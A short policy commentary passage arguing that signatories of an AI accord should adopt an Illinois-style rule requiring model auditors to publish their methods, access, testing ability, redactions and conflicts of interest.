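Illinois law requires auditors to describe their methods, the kind of information they reviewed and their conflicts of interest in a report that the company must publish, so all readers learn more from one reviewer's access. The accord's signatories could adopt the same rule for the auditors they hire this month. They could also require the report to include the number of days the auditor was allowed, whether the auditor could test the model, and the auditor's own statement on redactions. The signatories could do all this without revealing trade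 secrets.
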